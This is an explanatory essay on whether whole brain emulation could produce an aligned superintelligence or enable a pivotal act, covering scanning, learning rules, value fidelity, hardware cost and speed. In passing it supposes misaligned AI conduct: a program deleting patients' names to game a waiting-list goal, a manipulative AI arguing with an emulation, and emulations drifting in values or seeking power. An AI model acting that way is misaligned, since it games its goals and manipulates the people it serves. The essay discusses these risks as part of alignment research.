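# Would whole brain emulation by itself produce aligned superintelligence or enable a pivotal act?

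## What brain emulation is and what it is supposed to achieve

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into a computer. Technicians would scan the brain finely enough to see the connections between individual nerve cells, turn the scan into a program, and run it. If the copy were good enough, it would remember, reason and decide much as that person would. Neuroscientists like the idea because it would let them experiment freely on the workings of a mind, and some people hope it would let them outlive their bodies. Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence want it because nobody yet has a reliable method for giving an artificial mind values that humans could live with, and a copied human would already have human values.

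### Copying a brain

Later writers mostly follow the definition in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It defines an emulation as a software model of a particular brain, so faithful that it "will behave in essentially the same way as the original brain". An emulation reproduces all the relevant properties of a system, including the internal chain of causes, while a simulation reproduces only some properties. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led a recent survey of the field, calls large language models brain simulators "in a sense", but reserves the word emulation for a copy of the architecture that gave rise to the behaviour.

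Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction in symbols. Suppose a brain's state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own state X and rule F simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

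No program could pass a strict version of this test for long, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the brain diverge. The roadmap therefore suggests a weaker standard, under which the program's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. A faithful copy of a judge might then decide a close case differently from the judge, but its verdict would be one the judge could have reached.

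*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026), a sceptical memo, divides the work of emulating a brain into scanning and functionalization. Scanning means recording the structure of one brain. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. To tell the synapses apart, a scanner has to resolve details of roughly 15 nanometres. Current methods destroy the brain, because technicians have to preserve it and then slice it or swell it in a gel.

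Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons respond and change. A scan might show a synapse running from cell A to cell B, but researchers would still have to work out how strongly B reacts when A fires, and whether B will react more strongly tomorrow because the two cells fired together today. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the survey that Schons led, counts such changes over time as part of what an emulation must reproduce. An emulation needs both these rules and a scan of a particular brain's wiring. djbinder notes that, as of April 2026, nobody had faithfully emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, though biologists have known its complete wiring for nearly four decades.

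Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules that update them, but very little theory of how those parts add up to intelligence. This makes emulation attractive as a shortcut, because a team could copy a person's decency without knowing how decency works. The argument assumes what they call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the brain's finer workings stop mattering to what it does. If there is no such level short of simulating every atom, the project is hopeless in practice. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants put the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

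The roadmap also distinguishes levels of success. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without being any particular person. An "individual" emulation would resemble one brain more than any other and keep most of that person's memories and skills. Anyone who hopes to copy a chosen good person needs an individual emulation, since a generic one would have whatever faults the average human mind has.

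### Alignment, superintelligence and pivotal acts

A system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves would want. If a hospital asks a program to shorten its waiting list, an aligned program gets patients treated sooner, while a misaligned one might delete their names. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They conclude that a system will not automatically acquire good goals as it gets smarter.

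An emulation could be aligned with its original, the person whose brain was scanned, without being aligned with humanity. A perfect copy of a dictator, for example, would have the dictator's goals.

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A chess engine does not qualify, because it can only play chess. One route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which a mind raises its own intelligence and uses the gain to raise it further. For example, an emulated neuroscientist might find a change that enlarges her working memory, and the larger memory might help her find the next change sooner. If each round comes faster than the last, Everitt and colleagues, among others, call the result an intelligence explosion. They report little consensus on whether this would happen, and one doubt they list is that each improvement may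 be harder to find than the one before.

A pivotal act is a single action that ends the danger of someone else building an unaligned superintelligence. Disabling every large computing cluster on Earth until safe methods exist would qualify, but delaying one company by six months would not. The original definition, which *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes from the alignment encyclopedia Arbital, is broader and covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defined the term, warned against stretching it, because people are tempted to apply it to any useful step.

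### The hopeful argument

With these terms the case for emulation runs as follows.

1. Humans have human values, and some humans have earned a good deal of trust.
2. A faithful copy of a trusted person's brain keeps that person's values, because the values are part of what the brain does.
3. The copy is a program, so its operators can duplicate it, run it faster on faster hardware, restart it from a saved state, and alter it.
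4. Some mixture of copies, speed and alterations takes this trusted mind far beyond what any human can do.
5. The result either is an aligned superintelligence or is capable enough to stop others from building a dangerous one.

The argument depends only on how an emulation would behave, not on whether it is conscious or is the same person as the original. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) treats those questions separately from whether a copy could function as the brain did.

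The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, where "far beyond" could mean thinking much faster or thinking better. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would experience a century in each calendar year, but it would still be the same person, with the same blind spots. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose objections Everitt and colleagues summarise, points out that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, no matter how fast it thinks. They count the possibility of brain emulation as a point against Walsh, presumably because a sped-up human researcher could achieve much more than a sped-up dog. That seems right for problems that a good researcher could solve given enough time. Solving anything harder would require altering the mind as well as speeding it up.

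The last step of the plan is usually the vaguest. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the hope in one sentence: an emulation raises its own intelligence by modifying itself and then "somehow" prevents artificial intelligence from killing everyone. The post argues against emulation research because partial progress would mostly speed up ordinary AI, but it accepts that a finished emulation would be very helpful. The word "somehow" leaves out a lot, since a mind may be clever enough to design a pivotal act but have no factories, money or legal authority to carry it out.

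Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the roadmap, gave three reasons in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for thinking emulation safer than other routes to human-level machine intelligence. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists them and raises an objection to each. Two of the reasons concern how closely emulations would resemble people. The first is that people and emulations could understand each other, because people have long experience of reasoning about other people. But that experience is with minds running at human speed, and may be a poor guide to much faster ones. The other is that emulations should inherit human motives, but these include aggression and the desire for power.

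Bostrom's remaining reason is that the world could see emulation coming and prepare, because it is a brute-force method that needs enormous investment in scanning hardware. A single insight, by contrast, might produce an artificial mind with little warning. Mineault and colleagues answer that crude emulations might speed up work on better ones. The slowness and expense that would give everyone warning also mean that a cheaper approach may well overtake emulation.

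Mineault and colleagues add that emulation need only be safer than the alternatives to count as an improvement. That is a sensible standard for choosing between research programmes. But meeting it would not show that a copied human would grow into an aligned superintelligence, because a mind can be much safer than the alternatives and still be dangerous.

### From the roadmap to the present

The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which deliberately avoided social and ethical consequences. The safety argument came from elsewhere. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit. The vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or exceeds humans across a wide variety of tasks. The poll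 is evidence of little beyond the idea's popularity among enthusiasts. In March 2010, a user called inklesspen argued on the discussion site LessWrong for pursuing emulation as a hedge to safeguard humanity's future. LessWrong's page on whole brain emulation still lists the post.

Salamon gave a more guarded version in a 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. The talk was joint work with Carl Shulman, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published it (MIRI, 2014). Salamon described emulation as an unstable stage, because emulated researchers could build artificial minds faster than biological researchers can. She claimed only that humanity's odds are "probably better" if it passes through that stage first.

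When Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, brain emulation still seemed likely to arrive in reasonable time. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, summarised the expected date as very roughly the middle of the century. Rapid progress in AI then made that look late. By November 2023 LessWrong was hosting a debate on whether an "uploading moonshot" proposed by the researcher davidad could work, along with an essay on uploading by Roger Dearnaley. A workshop that Mineault and colleagues cite rated emulation as potentially the most impactful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but the least feasible. In January 2026 Schons announced the first review of the field on this scale in almost twenty years, in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. Three months later djbinder drew on that report to argue that emulation will probably come too late, and cost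 too much to run, to affect the arrival of AGI.

### What has to be true

Whether emulation would help is an easier question than whether it would be enough by itself. It would be enough only if nobody had to do further alignment work once the emulation was running. If emulated researchers spent a thousand subjective years learning how to align an artificial superintelligence, emulation would have given them the time, but they would still have had to do the research. The mechanisms in Salamon's abstract would all help with alignment without being enough by themselves. Psychologists could use what they already know to choose candidates and design institutions for them, fast emulations could monitor less humanlike systems, and abundant thinking time would favour careful theory over brute force. By contrast, some writers hold that emulation is "alignment-complete", meaning that whoever solved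 it would also have solved alignment.

Emulation would suffice only if five conditions all held. Even if the conditions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only about one in three.

The copy must be faithful and remain so for as long as its task takes. Drugs and small genetic differences change how people think and feel, and djbinder suspects that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might be effectively drunk or insane. A fault like that could go unnoticed in a short conversation but ruin a year's work.

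The person being emulated must be someone others can trust with power. Shulman (2012) wrote in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or the human population. Choosing such a person is hard. Mineault and colleagues observe that using even an exemplary mind, such as Gandhi's, as a template raises hard questions. No human has yet been emulated, so no candidate has a record of behaving well as a sped-up program with thousands of copies.

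The emulation must also become powerful enough. One copy working at the original's pace is one more colleague, and a very expensive one.

The emulation's values must then survive whatever made it powerful. They could be lost through value drift, a change in what a mind wants that its earlier self would not have endorsed. An emulation would have a motive to prevent this. Everitt and colleagues explain that almost any agent serves its present goals by making sure that its future versions share them. But the emulation might not know which edits are safe, and Salamon warned that edited brains could "become inhuman fast". The edits that promise the largest gains in ability are likely to have the side effects that are hardest to foresee.

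Finally, the emulation has to be ready before anyone builds an unaligned superintelligence, or governments have to hold back AI development until it is.

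## An emulation that cannot learn

Suppose a team scans a volunteer's brain and simulates its electrical signalling accurately, so that every simulated neuron fires when the real one would have. But the team doesn't know how experience would have changed the synapses, so the program leaves them as they were when scanned. This frozen emulation might recognise an old friend and talk sensibly about their schooldays, but an hour later it would not remember the conversation.

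In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 debate about his proposal, the researcher davidad said he expected that an emulation made by any process he knew of "would probably be unable to learn or form memories".

### How brains change

Brains change on several timescales. Within milliseconds, incoming signals push a neuron's voltage up or down, and the neuron fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. For a second or so after being active, a synapse may pass on stronger or weaker signals than usual. Over minutes and hours, some synapses undergo lasting changes in strength. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Someone who meets a new colleague can hear the name and hold it in mind for a few seconds using only the fast processes, but needs the slow ones to remember it next month.

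Physiologists have had good equations for the electrical signals since the 1950s. The slow changes are much harder to describe because they depend on which genes a cell switches on and which proteins it makes. Some also happen outside synapses. One commenter in the 2023 debate pointed out that the worm *C. elegans* adjusts its response to temperature over several hours by changing the signalling inside a neuron, a change that a perfect map of its synapses would not show.

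A destructive scan cannot reveal the slow rules because it records each brain at only one moment. Researchers could train many mice and scan some after an hour and others after a day, but they would be comparing different brains and could not know how strong any one synapse had been before the training. They can observe neurons in a dish for longer, but the rules may be different in a living brain.

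Recordings from living animals do not yet show how synapses change during learning. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts covered about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. In every species, the longest recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifetime. They also mostly track neurons' activity, so researchers would still have to infer which synapses had changed.

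### What simulations have reproduced

Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and no model scored highly on all of them. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, lists four things any emulation needs: the wiring, accurate neural activity, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, and changes in the wiring caused by activity. No existing model, even of a worm, has all four.

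BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team published in December 2024, is one of the most complete worm models. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes how it couples a detailed neural network to a soft body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The simulated worm senses a food gradient and contracts its muscles, and the movement changes what it senses next. The team adjusted the synapses' strengths and delays until the neurons behaved electrically like those of real worms. The model then moved like a real worm, and disturbing its synapses changed the movement. But its senses are simplified, and it cannot learn because its synapses stay fixed once the team has set them.

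Scientists have known the worm's wiring for decades but have not produced an emulation. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on brain emulation at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the wiring alone must leave out something essential. Deng wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

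The fruit fly offers a bigger test, with about 140,000 neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned its connectome, or wiring diagram, into a running model with very few ingredients. Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g, which follow two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

In the first equation, the voltage moves towards its resting level plus any arriving input, and in the second, the input fades. When neuron j fires, the input g of each neuron i downstream jumps by a weight w. The team calculated w by multiplying the number of synapses from j to i by 0.275 millivolts, and made it negative if j was inhibitory. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5, so a neuron loses nearly all trace of an input within about a tenth of a second. The model has no equation that changes w, so the simulated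 fly's synapses stay as they were when the real fly died, whatever happens in the simulation.

Shiu and colleagues imitated the taste of sugar by stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons. Activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in 1 run out of 100 instead of in every run, so the result depended on the real wiring. Of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments, 91 per cent were correct.

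That figure somewhat overstates how well the model predicts. In the largest test, the team switched on 106 types of neuron in living flies to see which would make the proboscis extend, and 92 of them had no effect. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right 87 per cent of the time. With that test left out, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent, which is still impressive for a model with a single adjustable number. But each simulation covered only one second, and every simulated neuron was silent unless stimulated. The model also did badly where inhibition or neuromodulators mattered. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond.

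In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The number appears to come from Shiu and colleagues, who reported it as the accuracy of predictions about circuits in a brain without a body. Andregg also conceded that the fly could not form long-term memories.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more careful account. The simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom dust off its antennae, and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds the program feeds sensory signals into the brain model and reads the activity of a few output neurons. Some steer, and another sets the forward speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body. The engineers chose by hand how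 strongly each output signal affects the body, and a separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. They call the activity of the fly's visual system "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The wiring therefore helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but not how it moves its legs.

A later experiment showed that realistic walking proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly. They fed signals from the fly's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to train an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into forces on the fly's legs. The hybrid walked like a real fly, although worms have no legs. The artificial network had done all the learning, and a randomly connected network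 could have replaced the worm's wiring.

Eon's fly is less arbitrary than that, because it uses output neurons whose roles biologists have established in living flies. But Eon's engineers accept that their results do not prove that structure alone can produce the full range of a fly's behaviour.

Researchers have since published better maps. One from June 2026, covered in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. This map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the muscles, so a simulation could in principle drive a body with fewer handmade shortcuts.

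Enthusiasts soon had virtual flies playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reports that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault also notes that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. People have begun to experiment with more realistic learning, but a better connectome would not supply the rules for it.

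Simulating more neurons does not solve this either. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. According to Schons, the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells. The program simulated about five minutes of biological time, at 1/120th of normal speed.

### Would a frozen emulation be useful?

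In the 2023 debate, davidad first argued that a scanner could leave out most of a cell's machinery other than its membranes and synapses. Because people react quickly, single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can drift no further than across a synapse, so anything else that matters must be electrical. Voltages in tissue exist only across membranes, so thinking must depend on membranes and synapses. A scanner would still have to identify the proteins in the membranes, which davidad thought was about 70 per cent likely to be a serious obstacle.

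The commenter Tsvi objected that the argument covers only quick reactions. Most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes and may require synapses to change. A copy whose synapses cannot change might manage only tasks the original had already practised.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, agreed that people can do a good deal without lasting changes to their brains. Someone who has never thought about an upside-down purple tree can immediately picture one and answer questions about it. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could do this too, and Byrnes considered it safe. He wanted a copied human because GPT-4 could not work things out over days and weeks.

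Another participant proposed a test using problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which GPT-4 could not solve. The participant guessed that a copy of a gold medallist, made at the door of the exam room and without any synaptic plasticity, would do about as well as the medallist. Byrnes had no strong view, but thought that most of the relevant learning had happened in the months of practice before the exam, and that the copy would retain it. He objected that the copy could not go on to master anything new. A frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know far more string theory than GPT-4, but it could not write groundbreaking papers as Witten does, because that means building new knowledge on top of new knowledge.

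The olympiad example is out of date. In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced full marks for their systems on the 2026 papers. In one way this supports the participant's guess. A language model's connections normally stay fixed while it works, and it makes up for this by writing out its reasoning and reading it back. A frozen emulation could keep notes too, so Byrnes's claim that discovery requires lasting changes in the network looks weaker than it did in 2023.

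But the same progress means that AI can now solve olympiad problems far more cheaply, without anyone being scanned. The frozen medallist was supposed to do something that AI could not, so the remaining reason to prefer the medallist is that a copied person might be easier to trust.

Notes are also a poor substitute for memory. davidad had compared a frozen emulation to the patient H.M., who could no longer form lasting memories after surgeons removed part of his brain in 1953 to treat epilepsy. H.M. could hold a conversation but soon forgot having had it. He could still learn some skills, and over several days he got better at tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. A frozen emulation could not learn even skills, because each restart would return it to its state on the day of the scan. It would have more notes to read each time, but it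 would not get better at reading them.

davidad thought this might be enough if an idea called factored cognition is true. The idea is that people can break any hard problem into pieces so small that a mind can solve each one without remembering the others. He was very unsure about it. He also doubted that emulation would save the world even with working plasticity, and called that doubt "part of why I am not in fact pursuing uploading these days".

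One advantage of a frozen emulation is that experience cannot change its values. If it spent a day arguing with a manipulative AI, the operators could restart it the next morning exactly as it was before. That might suit it to narrow jobs, such as judging whether a trusted person would approve a particular plan. It would be much less suited to carrying out a plan over months, which would require learning from its mistakes.

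### How faithful must a copy be to keep its values?

Even a narrow job requires the emulation to want what its original wanted, and what people want depends on more than their wiring. Some of the best evidence comes from dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine and ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) examined 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. Of those on a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these problems, against 6.9 per cent of the others. A survey taken at one time cannot prove that the drugs caused the difference, but doctors had already described patients who started gambling on such a drug and stopped when they came off it.

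A retired accountant who starts taking such a drug might gamble away his savings. He would still remember his children and be able to do the sums, and a scanner might find almost no difference in his wiring, but his family would be foolish to leave him in charge of the money. An emulation with slightly wrong dopamine signalling could go wrong in the same way and still pass every test of memory and arithmetic.

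Current models are far less detailed than that. Shiu and colleagues treated dopamine neurons as ordinary excitatory ones, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models leave out neuromodulation.

Other disturbances also change people without rewiring their brains. Antidepressants alter emotional responses, and a bad night's sleep makes people irritable and careless. Some studies have linked a common variant of the COMT gene, which affects how quickly the brain clears dopamine, to differences in how people think, though the effects are small and disputed. None of these usually makes a decent person evil, but an emulator could easily get such small chemical differences wrong, and could get many of them wrong at once.

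However, brains are robust to many kinds of damage. More than four in five of the patients on dopamine agonists had none of the problems that Weintraub and colleagues looked for, and some people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. This is only partly reassuring, because a living brain compensates for a disturbance partly by adjusting its synapses, which a frozen emulation cannot do. A fault in an emulation would also be present in every copy, unlike a drug side effect that appears in only one patient in six.

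Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds tools for mapping brains, told the McGovern Institute that the field has no consensus on how accurate an emulation must be to count as "good enough". Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. If so, the first emulations could not be copies of one person chosen for their good character.

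### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Researchers will not be able to measure everything that an emulation needs, so they will have to estimate some of it. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest studying small animals, in which scientists can measure both structure and function, and learning to predict function from structure. Researchers could then apply this method to larger brains that they can scan but not fully record. Machine learning is the obvious tool for this. How much its use weakens the claim that the emulation is human depends on what it has to estimate.

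Sometimes the guesses are easy to check. davidad imagined measuring the membrane proteins in samples from every brain area, then training a program to predict them from the shapes of the cells and synapses. The team could test the program on a new sample and see which proteins it got wrong and by how much.

Adjusting unknown quantities until the whole model behaves correctly is much riskier. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters, because many different settings fit the same data. Suppose two versions of an emulation both answer a thousand test questions exactly as the original did, but only one refuses a bribe, a situation the test did not cover. The team could not have known from the data which version was faithful. Which one they ended up with depended on the training process, in ways that may have nothing to do with the person.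 People who train artificial minds face the same problem, and copying a brain was supposed to avoid it.

The participants in the 2023 debate considered an extreme version, in which a large AI model would simply learn to predict neural activity. Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that training might produce a model that matched a human's inputs and outputs but worked differently inside, and so behaved unpredictably in new situations. Another thought neural activity would still be better training data than words, because it reveals more about the process that produces behaviour. A third was more hopeful about emulations built on a real brain's structure, because the simplest way for an emulation to show a great many human traits may be to have them, and because researchers could test whether its responses had the same causes as a living person's.

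Such tests would be hardest for the slow learning rules. Researchers have the least data on these because they cannot watch the synapses of a living human brain change over a month. They might instead adjust the rules until the emulation's opinions and habits developed plausibly, but many different rules could pass that test. The emulation would start with the values of the person it was copied from, but those values would then change under rules that may never have operated in any human brain.

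## Trusted researchers copied and run faster

If neuroscientists do find the slow learning rules, an emulation would change with experience as its original would have. The simplest way to use it would be to give it more time to think, without altering its mind.

In 2023 davidad gave a talk on a plan that he thought might produce human emulations before 2040, "given unlimited funding". The LessWrong user jacobjacob, who organised the debate in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, said that people who worry about AI usually try to slow it down or to make alignment researchers more productive. With emulation, jacobjacob argued, they could keep the researchers they already trust and "simply" run them faster. OpenAI had a similar plan at the time, but meant to build an AI researcher instead of copying a human one.

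### Scanning a researcher's brain

davidad's plan relies on expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can make out the synapses. The team would also attach fluorescent tags to the membrane proteins that worried davidad. He expected dozens of kinds to matter, and a microscope can tell only a few colours apart at once. Technicians might get round this by washing out one set of tags and adding another, many times over, if the sample survives. Or chemists might join several dyes into a single molecule, so that each protein gets its own combination of colours, like a barcode. davidad called chemistry his weakness and was unsure whether the barcodes would work.

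The team would practise on organoids, small lumps of human neurons grown in a dish. An organoid can be thin enough for a microscope to record its living cells firing. The team would then slice and scan it, and try to predict the recorded activity from the scan alone. One participant pointed out that this test is weak because an organoid doesn't do anything. If the team copied a worm, they could at least check whether the copy remembered where the worm had learned to find food.

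During the debate davidad worked out what the scanning would cost:

- A human brain and spinal cord take up about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swollen to 11 times their size in each direction, they would fill about 1.9 cubic metres.
- A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer at a time, covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second. One microscope would therefore need about 190 trillion seconds, or six million years.
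- To finish in ten years, the project would need about 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, not counting research or staff.

Another participant argued that mass production would make this much cheaper. If the price falls by a fifth each time the number built doubles, then after 19 doublings, from one microscope to 600,000, the last ones would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first. But $200,000 is the price of a microscope that companies already make, so some of those doublings have already happened. If 5,000 exist, only seven doublings remain, and the price would fall to about a fifth, which would still save many billions of dollars.

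The cheaper option is a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. X-rays pass through thick tissue, so the imaging is much faster. davidad calculated that 300 beamlines, at $10 million each, could scan a brain in ten years for $3 billion. This assumes engineers will make the imaging ten times faster than it was in 2023. At the 2023 speed, the same scan would cost more than $30 billion.

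A more basic drawback is that X-rays can distinguish very few tags, so a synchrotron would show the shapes of the cells but not most of their proteins. That would be enough only if the team can predict the proteins from the shapes, as davidad suggests. The team would first have to do some of the slow, multicolour microscopy to test this.

Estimates have fallen since then. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder calculates that imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years and perhaps $4 billion using the fastest current microscopes and the best tissue preparation. Nobody has yet combined the two, and each extra round of tagging adds time and cost. But if emulated researchers could solve alignment, even $120 billion would be a reasonable price. It is less clear that the emulations could run fast enough to make much difference.

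### How fast an emulation could run

In a footnote to *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern mentions an estimate that transistors switch about 25 million times faster than neurons. An emulation with that advantage would live through a thousand years in 21 minutes. Gwern cautions that power and heat limit real computers much more than switching speed does. The estimate also assumes that each neuron gets its own hardware, whereas a real chip would have to work through millions of neurons in turn.

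djbinder arrives at a far lower figure. The estimate is for a fairly detailed model of each neuron and includes lasting changes in the synapses. One emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and would run at no more than about five times human speed. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it would cost $40,000 an hour. These numbers are rough. djbinder wrote the memo with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware calculations.

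Memory determines how many chips the emulation needs. The computer has to store the strength of every synapse, its recent activity and the neuron it leads to, which takes about 3.5 million gigabytes in total. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the synapses takes more than 40,000 of them. The arithmetic would need only about 5,000, because most neurons in the cortex fire just a few times a second and the program can skip a synapse until a signal reaches it.

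The lower estimates assume that engineers can delete the weakest synapses, and getting down to 10,000 chips would mean deleting most of all synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work after that, and it seems reckless to try it on a copy of someone chosen for their judgement.

The need to keep the chips synchronized limits the simulation's speed. The simulation advances a tenth of a millisecond at a time, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step has to take 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip takes about 11 microseconds to update its 4.3 million neurons, which leaves 9 for sending signals between chips. At ten times human speed, a step could last only 10 microseconds, so the chips could not finish updating their neurons. At a hundred times, it could last only one microsecond, about how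 long a message takes to cross the network and return.

Five times human speed is optimistic by current standards. The simulation at Fudan University ran 600 times slower than that, even though it used simpler neurons.

Better chips would relax some of these limits. If each chip had more memory, an emulation would need fewer chips and cost less, but each chip would have more neurons to update. With three times the memory and no faster arithmetic, a step would take at least 33 microseconds, and the emulation would run at no more than three times human speed. Faster arithmetic would solve that problem, as would buying more chips than the memory requires, but neither would make messages travel faster. If messages do need 9 microseconds per step, an emulation could not exceed about 11 times human speed, however fast the chips calculated.

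Going much faster would probably take a different kind of computer, with memory and processing packed closer together so that signals travel less far. jbash, one of the sceptics in the 2023 debate, thought it would need a three-dimensional structure, more like a brain's, and did not expect anyone to be mass-producing one by 2040. jbash had estimated the hardware needed for an emulation by scaling up from GPT-4. With an arithmetic mistake corrected, the estimate was about 120,000 chips of an older Nvidia model, not far from djbinder's upper figure.

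Simpler models of the brain might help more than better chips. Another commenter suggested that a brain may use dozens of neurons to do a calculation that a computer could do in one step, because neurons are bad at it. If so, engineers could replace clusters of neurons with a few lines of code. jbash answered that they could do this safely only if they understood the brain in great detail, and that the more they simplified, the more the result would be a nonhuman AI inspired by biology. This is a serious problem for the plan, since its appeal is that the researchers are copies of people whom others already trust.

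### A thousand years of research

At five times human speed, an emulation would need 200 calendar years to do a thousand years of thinking. The obvious way to shorten that time is to run more copies.

Fifty emulations would do 250 researcher-years of work in each calendar year, and a thousand in four years. They would need a million chips, about 2.5% of the number djbinder expects the world to have by the end of 2026. Running them would cost about $17.5 billion a year, at $40,000 an hour each. But in one calendar year, each emulation would have at most five years to think, about the length of a doctorate. Adding copies would not give them more time for work that has to be done one step after another.

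Living people could do the same amount of work for far less money. djbinder assumes a senior professional costs $200 an hour, or about $400,000 a year. At that rate, 250 of them would cost $100 million, less than a hundredth as much as the emulations. The emulations could not make up the difference by working around the clock, because a faithful copy of a person would need sleep. The operators could replace a tired copy with one saved that morning, but it would have no memory of the day's work.

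So the extra $17.4 billion would buy the chance to do five years of consecutive work while everyone else does one, and fifty copies of the same person. The copies would be valuable if only one person in the world had good enough judgement on alignment, but if there are 250 such people, it would make more sense to hire them.

### Which research gains from speed

Gwern's essay considers a more extreme case, a chamber from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* that two people can enter and where a year passes for every day outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few good uses for such a chamber in the real world. The people inside can't send an email or order a part, so a researcher whose hard drive fails on the second day has wasted a year. They also grow older, so someone who came out with a dozen doctorates after a few weeks of outside time would have spent the best years of their life shut inside.

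Most of this does not apply to an emulation. It doesn't age, and it can use the internet, although everything outside seems slow. A web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes at 365 times human speed, and five seconds at five times. The emulation can work on something else while it waits, or slow itself down until the page loads.

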